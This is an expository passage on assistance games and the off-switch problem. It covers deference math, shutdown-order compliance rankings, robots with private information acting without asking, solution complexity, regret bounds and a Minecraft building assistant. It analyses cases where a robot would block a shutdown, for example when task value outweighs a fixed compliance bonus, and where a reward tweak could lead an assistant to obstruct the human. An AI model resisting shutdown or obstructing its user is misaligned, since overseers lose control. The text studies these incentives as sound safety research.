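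The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the human's final choice must also be optimal. Benavoli and colleagues call the game a *modified* signaling game because it includes this final choice.

The robot has to compare the new recipe with the old one. Let d be how much better it expects the new recipe to be, and s the standard deviation of that estimate. The human judges each recipe with a random error that has standard deviation σ. Benavoli and colleagues assume normal distributions, and their formula for the value of deferring, measured relative to the old recipe, simplifies to

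d × Φ(d/S) + (s²/S) × φ(d/S), where S = √(s² + 2σ²).

Here Φ(d/S) is the probability that the human approves, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The second term is the benefit of the human knowing something about the recipes that the robot doesn't. It disappears when s is zero. For d = 1, the formula gives:

| Robot's uncertainty (s) | Human's error (σ) | Using the new recipe | Deferring |
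|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | **1.40** |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | **1.26** |
| 2 | 3 | **1.00** | 0.92 |

These rows illustrate the paper's main proposition. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. With an error-prone human, a robot that is certain never defers. An uncertain robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough compared with the human's errors, and the last row shows a case where it isn't.

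Messages can also take time or effort. The human has already sent the comparisons when the robot moves, so the effort they took doesn't affect its choice, but deferring requires one more message. If that message lowers the payoff by 0.3, deferring is still better in the third row, where it is worth 1.10, but no longer in the fourth, where it is worth 0.96. If sending a message lowers the payoff at all, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human, because it gains nothing in return.

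Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalize messages. This advice works if the designer chose the penalty, but not if the penalty is the human's own time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a repeated version of this problem, in which the AI chooses whether to act or ask and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function and generated 30 comparisons with errors. They then estimated the utility function with four methods and calculated the robot's best decision with each. One method produced only a single best estimate, and the robot using it never deferred. The other three tracked uncertainty, at least approximately, and led to broadly similar decisions that included deferring.

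The simulation confirms the proposition but isn't independent evidence for it. A robot that has a single estimate and faces an error-prone human falls in the second row of the table, so it could not have chosen to defer. The comparison among the other three methods is more informative because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be good enough.

### Honest messages and pedagogic picks

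Benavoli and colleagues also say that an honest message is always the human's best choice, because the robot tries to maximize the human's payoff. But the office robot has the same goal, and the human with θ = 0.49 still does better by making one of each than by making the staples they slightly prefer.

One difference is that comparisons between recipes have no value of their own, while the human's two items do. This can't be the whole explanation, because those items give the human a reason to be literal.

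The more important difference is how much the human can express. Suppose that instead of making anything, the human answers a free question with "paperclips," "staples" or "no preference." The robot takes the answer at face value and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.49 would get a batch worth $45.90 by honestly answering "staples," but one worth $50.00 by answering "no preference." A shared payoff and free messages are therefore not enough to make honesty the best choice.

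The robot could solve this by asking whether the human would rather have 90 staples or 50 of each, because the honest answer would then also be the best one. Deferring also helps, because a rational human who answers "staples" can decline the 90 staples, as long as the alternative is the mixed batch. In the recipe game, a robot that always defers gives a rational human the better of the two recipes whatever they said before, so they gain nothing by lying.

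For most of their analysis, Benavoli and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the human's type determines the message, which leaves the human no opportunity to teach. They note an exception to their claim, which is that a human who mistakenly prefers the old recipe may want to mislead the robot into preferring it too. They expect this to be a bad strategy in repeated games but leave the proof for later.

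### An order to shut down

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a follow-up by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), adds an instruction to the message that tells the robot whether to shut down. The robot can keep the status quo, block a shutdown, cause one, or hand the decision back.

Benavoli and colleagues have the robot rank its options by compliance first, and compare the value of its tasks only when two options comply equally well, so no amount of work can justify ignoring a shutdown order. If the designer gave the robot a fixed bonus for complying, enough other work might outweigh it. For example, if compliance were worth 100 and each remaining task 10, a robot with 11 tasks left would do better by blocking the shutdown.

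The ranking gives the robot a different reason to accept a shutdown. In the off-switch game, the robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision is useful, so its incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. With the ranking, it complies even if it thinks the order is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human never makes a mistake in giving the order, because the order is so simple. A toddler in a self-driving car could still give it by mistake, so they add that the surrounding system must handle a shutdown safely.

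### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In all these versions, the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good, apart from errors of judgment. Garber, Subramani and colleagues let each player have private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025). They found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking.

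In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files and the robot has code that might do it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
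|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always hands the decision back. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 from running the code, so they stop it. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so they approve it. The average payoff is (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.

The robot can do better by running legacy code at once and handing back only modern code. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 on average. The human stops modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5. The overall average is (1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 7/4. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, adds that no other pair of strategies does as well.

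The human makes the same choices under both plans, stopping the code on version 1.0 and approving it on version 2.0. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have stopped because they couldn't rule out a crash. If the robot could tell the human which code it had, it could let the human make every decision, and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the robot's information adds nothing to what the human knows, or if the robot can communicate all of it, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot always hands back. If the human's information adds nothing to what the robot knows, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never hands back.

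In this example, the human benefits when the robot acts without asking, because the robot maximizes the human's payoff. But Garber and colleagues point out that a model's payoff may not include everything the human cares about. For instance, if the −1 for a failed deletion left out some lasting damage, the robot would be wrong to run legacy code without asking.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot ask less. In another of their examples, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely, and the robot has one of two equally likely types of code:

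| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, they approve code only on version 2.0. Handing back type A code is then worth 3 ÷ 3 = 1 on average, which is more than the 2/3 from running it directly. If the human sees the whole number, they also approve code on version 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 is larger than the possible loss of 2. Handing back type A code is then worth only (−2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1/3, so the robot should run type A code directly and hand back only type B. The average payoff over both types rises from 1 to 4/3.

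## Computing solutions as the tree grows

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand, but the number of strategies grows quickly as options or preferences are added. If θ can take N values, the human chooses from M picks and the robot chooses from K batches, there are M^N human strategies and K^M robot response plans, giving M^N × K^M pairs.

With 11 equally likely values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the human has 3^11 = 177,147 strategies and the robot still has 27, which makes 4,782,969 pairs. Randomized strategies don't need a separate search, because Garber and colleagues prove that when players share a payoff, every optimal pair is a mixture of optimal pairs of deterministic strategies.

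### Letting each type choose separately

Most of this work is unnecessary. Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the human with θ = 0.1 does has no effect on the human with θ = 0.8, so each type can take its own best pick. That means comparing 3 picks for each of 11 types under each of 27 plans, or 27 × 11 × 3 = 891 payoffs.

The copying plan has an average total of $71.55, the highest any pair can reach, since a robot that could see θ would average the same. This is more than the $69.27 from the continuous version because the 11 values give more weight to strong preferences.

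The shortcut replaces M^N with N × M but leaves K^M in place:

| Values of θ | Picks | Batches | Pairs of strategies | Payoffs to compare with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 243 | 162 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 4,782,969 | 891 |
| 101 | 3 | 3 | about 4 × 10^49 | 8,181 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 10^21 | 1.1 trillion |

Adding values of θ therefore takes little extra computation, while adding picks takes much more. If there are many picks and only a few types, it is better to fix the human's strategy and compute the robot's response. With two types, ten picks and ten batches, the human has only 100 strategies, while the robot has ten billion plans. The search becomes hard when there are many types and many picks.

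### Alternating best responses

A method that needs less computation starts with any plan for the robot's responses, finds the human's best response to it, then the robot's best response to that, and repeats until nothing changes. With 11 values of θ, the human's step compares 11 × 3 = 33 payoffs and the robot's step uses another 33. No step can lower the average total payoff, and there are finitely many pairs of plans, so the process stops if players switch only when they gain.

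It stops at a Nash equilibrium, but not always at the best one. The results below assume that a human who is indifferent at the start makes two paperclips, and that the robot leaves its response to an unused pick unchanged:

| Starting plan | Where the process stops | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of each after any pick | The natural matching | $71.55 |
| 90 paperclips after any pick | Nobody makes one of each | $71.09 |
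| The reversed matching | The reversed matching | $70.45 |

In the middle row, the result depends on what the human with θ = 0.5 does, since they are indifferent between all three picks. If they happened to make one of each, the robot would learn to answer with the mixed batch, and the process would reach $71.55.

The losses here are small, but they can be much larger. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a game where two players each choose 0 or 1. Suppose they get nothing if both choose 0, 100 if both choose 1, and −10 if they differ. If both start at 0, neither player will switch alone. Replacing the 100 with a million wouldn't change that, so the loss has no upper limit.

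Researchers have used alternating best responses since at least 2003, when Nair and colleagues introduced a version called JESP. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes JESP's result as a local optimum, meaning that no player can improve it alone. In longer games, computing even one best response can be a hard planning problem, and *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) describes several ways to solve it.

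One remedy is to run the process from several starting plans and keep the best result. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the players favor risk and adjust their strategies gradually. It reports results comparable to the best existing algorithms on several standard problems.

### Turning a longer game into one planner's problem

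Suppose the human and the robot play two rounds with the same θ. The robot now has 3 information sets in the first round and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in the second, one for each combination of first pick, first batch and second pick. It therefore has 3^30 strategies, or about 206 trillion.

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid listing these strategies by introducing an imaginary planner who instructs both players. The planner sees everything that both of them see, but not θ. In the office-supplies game, it would work like this:

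1. The planner gives the human a rule that names a pick for every value of θ.
2. The human looks at θ and follows the rule.
3. The planner sees the pick and updates its belief about θ with Bayes' rule.
4. The planner chooses the robot's batch.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and a hidden fact. Any pair of strategies in the original game corresponds to a strategy for the planner with the same expected payoff. Only the state of the world and θ are hidden, so existing POMDP algorithms apply.

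The same construction is less helpful for cooperative games in general, because if each player keeps receiving private information, the planner also has to track everything each of them might have seen. The general problem is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), and the known algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which doesn't change.

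The planner still has too many options. A rule for the human assigns one of M actions to each of the N values of θ, so there are M^N possible rules. If θ has 11 values and both players act at every step with three actions each, the planner chooses among 3^11 × 3 = 531,441 combinations of a human rule and a robot action each time.

### The 2018 Bellman update

POMDP algorithms often work backward from the end of the game, as backward induction does, using a formula called the Bellman update to calculate the value of each step from the values of the next. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) changed this formula so that the planner no longer has to search through rules for the human.

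The algorithm uses the same idea as the shortcut with 891 payoffs. Each plan for the robot specifies its response to every human action, so the algorithm can calculate the human's best action for each value of θ directly and discard all the other rules. This reduces the planner's options at each step from M^N × K to K, or from 531,441 to 3 in the example, and the solution is still optimal.

The method requires the human to know θ and see everything that matters in the game. The human can choose imperfectly, as long as the choice depends on how valuable each action is given the robot's plan, as it does under the Boltzmann rule.

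Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game. At each step, the human and the robot could each add one ingredient or do nothing, and they got a point if they completed the recipe the human wanted. With two ingredients, finding the robot's optimal strategy took this long:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
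| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. With a third ingredient, the standard method was still running after two hours, while the new one finished in five seconds. The update also improved approximate methods. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, a tree-search algorithm averaged 0.63 points with the update and 0.43 without it, using the same number of simulations.

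In the solutions to larger games, the human sometimes taught the robot what they wanted. In one game, the human wanted either soup or a sandwich. On their first turn, they added tomatoes if they wanted soup and did nothing if they wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing made no progress on the sandwich, but it showed the robot which dish they wanted, whereas adding bread or meat could have meant either.

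However, the K^M factor remains. A robot plan consists of an action now and a further plan for each action the human might take next. With three human actions and three robot actions, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and 3^40 (roughly 10^19) for four. Algorithms discard plans that can't be optimal, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the 2018 method too slow for a robot that has to plan while it works.

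Their own algorithm runs in time proportional to only N × M × K, about the same as planning for a robot that already knows the goal. It first checks whether signaling is free and unambiguous. If not, as in the office-supplies game, it returns no solution.

### A guarantee for the repeated game

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the two-move tree repeated T times. θ can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The robot never sees θ, though it learns the payoff at the end of each round.

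The method begins with the familiar step of finding the human's best pick for each robot plan, which leaves only the plan to choose. It then treats a plan as a set of responses. The office-supplies game has nine possible responses, such as "after two paperclips, make 90 more," and a plan contains one for each of the human's three picks. For a given θ, a plan is worth the highest payoff among its three responses, because the human will choose the pick that leads to it.

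Measured this way, responses have diminishing returns. Consider answering one of each with 50 of each, again with 11 values of θ:

- Added to an empty plan, it raises the average total from zero to $51.00.
- Added to a plan that only answers two paperclips with 90 more, it raises the average by $15.27.
- Added to a plan that also answers two staples with 90 more, it raises the average by less than 50 cents.

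A function with this property is *submodular*, and mathematicians can find good approximate maximums of such functions without checking every set. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first let the plan be fractional, so that the robot's answer to a pick can be one-third paperclips and two-thirds staples. This turns the search into a smooth problem that standard methods can solve quickly. They then randomly round the result to a plan without fractions.

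Rounding the fractional plan loses some value. Suppose a human would be happy with 90 paperclips, and the fractional plan gives that answer with weight 1/3 after each of the three picks. The weights add up to 1, so the smooth problem counts this human as fully satisfied. But if the rounding draws each answer independently, there is a (2/3)^3 = 8/27 chance that no pick leads to 90 paperclips, so the human is satisfied only about 70 percent of the time. With n picks of weight 1/n each, this share falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as n grows.

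Regret here is 63 percent of the total payoff that the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus what the players actually earned. If the best pair would have earned 100 and the players earned 60, their regret is about 3. The algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

A guarantee of 63 percent is weak for the office-supplies game. It comes to about $45.23 per round, while a robot that ignored the human and always made 50 of each would average $51.55 with a literal human. The guarantee also doesn't rule out the reversed matching, which earns 98 percent of the best total. It matters for games with too many picks for anyone to list all the plans.

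### Why 63 percent is the limit

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast randomized algorithm that never outputs yes when the answer is no, and outputs yes with reasonable probability when the answer is yes.

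The proof uses assistance games in which the human's actions are buttons that don't affect the score. Suppose there are six equally likely preferences, two buttons, and three kits the robot can make. Kit A suits preferences 1 to 3, kit B suits 4 to 6, and kit C suits 2 to 5. The players get a point if the kit suits the human. The robot chooses a kit based on which button the human presses, so it can offer at most two kits, and the players need the pair that covers the most preferences. Starting with C, which suits the most preferences, and adding either of the others covers five, while A and B together cover all six.

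This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover more than slightly over 63 percent. An algorithm that guaranteed a larger share in assistance games could distinguish these cases.

The result is about games that grow. With three picks, the robot has K^3 plans, and a computer can check all of them even for hundreds of batches. The proof works without any conflict of interest, human error or uncertainty about the rules.

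### How the human and the robot learn separately

So far, one planner has chosen both strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give the human and the robot separate algorithms:

- The human runs the planner privately on the past values of θ and plays the human's part of its solution.
- The robot runs one simple learning algorithm for each pick. After two staples, for example, it uses only what it has learned from earlier rounds in which the human made two staples.

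The robot doesn't need to know anything about θ or the human's reasoning. It learns by trial and error which batch the human's plan is for, and some of what it has learned goes out of date whenever the planner switches to a new solution. The researchers therefore chose a planner that switches rarely and a robot algorithm that adapts quickly.

The rate at which regret grows depends on how often the planner switches. Leaving out logarithms and the numbers of actions, the planner switches about √T times in T rounds. A learner that has to keep up with p changes has regret of about √(pT), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T.

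Regret grows only as T^(1/2) if the human can announce each switch. Before the game, the players agree on a random string of picks and a code for the robot's plans. When the planner switches plans, the human plays the string and then the code for the new plan. If they played the office-supplies game daily for ten years, the string would have 15 picks and the code 3, so each announcement would take 18 days. The chance that the string ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 3,650.

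To cut the average shortfall to a tenth, the players need about 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100 times as many at the faster one. The faster rate, T^(1/2), is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but no one yet knows whether players can reach it without agreeing on a code first.

Both bounds are loose for small games. Even if the constants omitted from the formulas were 1, the slower bound would be uninformative for the office-supplies game for more than a billion rounds, and the faster one for millions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be larger than necessary.

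The guarantee also depends on the sequence of preferences being settled in advance. Suppose there are five preferences and four signals, and an adversary who knows both players' methods chooses each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The best fixed pair in hindsight succeeds in at least 80 percent of rounds, but the adversary can limit the players to 50 percent on average. That is at most 62.5 percent of the best total, just under the guarantee.

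The human's algorithm would also be hard for a person to follow, because they would have to solve a large optimization problem and sometimes spend days making picks they don't want. The theorem describes what can be achieved by two programs, or by a robot and a person whose software tells them what to pick.

### Learning to assist in Minecraft

The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues used to train their building assistant far exceeds all of these counts. Its grid is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each player has over 20,000 possible actions, and the goal can be any of more than 10^400 houses. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

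Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of the human and looking for the assistant's best response to it, instead of solving for both players. Finding that response is a POMDP in which the only actions to choose are the assistant's.

They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a strategy directly based on the rewards it earns, but the assistant built none of the house. They attribute this to the reward being too noisy, because it also depended on the human's actions and because sensible guesses about an unknown house were often wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were mistakes, so it learned to place almost none. After several modifications, it built 7 percent of the house.

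One modification rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, so the two players would no longer have the same payoff. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It uses a neural network with four outputs:

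- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house
- what the human will do next

A tree search uses these predictions to simulate mainly the promising continuations, so the program never builds the whole tree. The network then trains on the results. This assistant built 27 percent of the house. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had already learned what it needed from the search results.

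The quality of a best response depends on how accurately the robot models the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models. Models trained only to build efficiently were too fast, finishing about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing at most 71 percent after 20 minutes, while real people finished 95 percent. The mix of imitation and search that the researchers chose reached 91 percent.

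Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained to imitate that expert. The imitator may have done badly partly because it learned from only nine sessions with the expert.

### When a tree stops being a useful drawing

A tree gives every history its own path, even when two histories lead to the same situation. If the human and the robot played ten rounds of the office-supplies game, the tree would have 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) end points for each θ. But these end points contain only 1,386 different combinations of paperclips and staples, because the order of production doesn't affect the totals.

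A Markov game merges histories that lead to the same state. It consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the payoffs, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The 2016 paper defined assistance games in this form. Garrido-Merchán compares how hard such models are to solve over a fixed number of steps when the players share a payoff:

| Model | Who decides | What they see | Difficulty |
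|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | One player | The whole state | Polynomial time |
| Markov game with a shared payoff | Several players | The whole state | Polynomial in the number of states and joint actions |
| POMDP | One player | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Several players | Each sees a different part | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast (polynomial-time) method for them. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for NEXP-complete problems.

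Chance moves can also make a tree too large. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which some actions are randomly unavailable. Suppose any of the office robot's three batches might be unavailable, but never all three at once. The tree then needs a chance move with seven branches after every pick, and the robot has 24^3 = 13,824 response plans instead of 27.

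A shorter way to describe the robot's strategy is to rank the three batches for each pick and have the robot make the highest-ranked batch that is available. There are only 6^3 = 216 such sets of rankings, and they are enough as long as the breakdowns reveal nothing about θ. Schwarz and colleagues prove that compact descriptions of a similar kind exist for larger games if the availability of actions at different points is independent. Their method for finding equilibria covers games where one player's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot assistant.

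An influence diagram has one node for each decision, chance event and payoff, and doesn't show individual actions. *References and Further Reading*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, credits Koller and Milch (2003) with the version for several players. The office-supplies game needs four nodes, one each for θ, the human's pick, the robot's batch and the payoff. Arrows run from θ to the pick, from the pick to the batch, and from all three to the payoff. There is no arrow from θ to the batch because the robot can't see θ, which the tree shows with information sets.

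The diagram has four nodes whether θ has two values or 10^400, and the numbers have to go in a separate table. It doesn't reduce the number of strategies. With ten picks and ten batches, the diagram would look the same, but the robot would have ten billion response plans.
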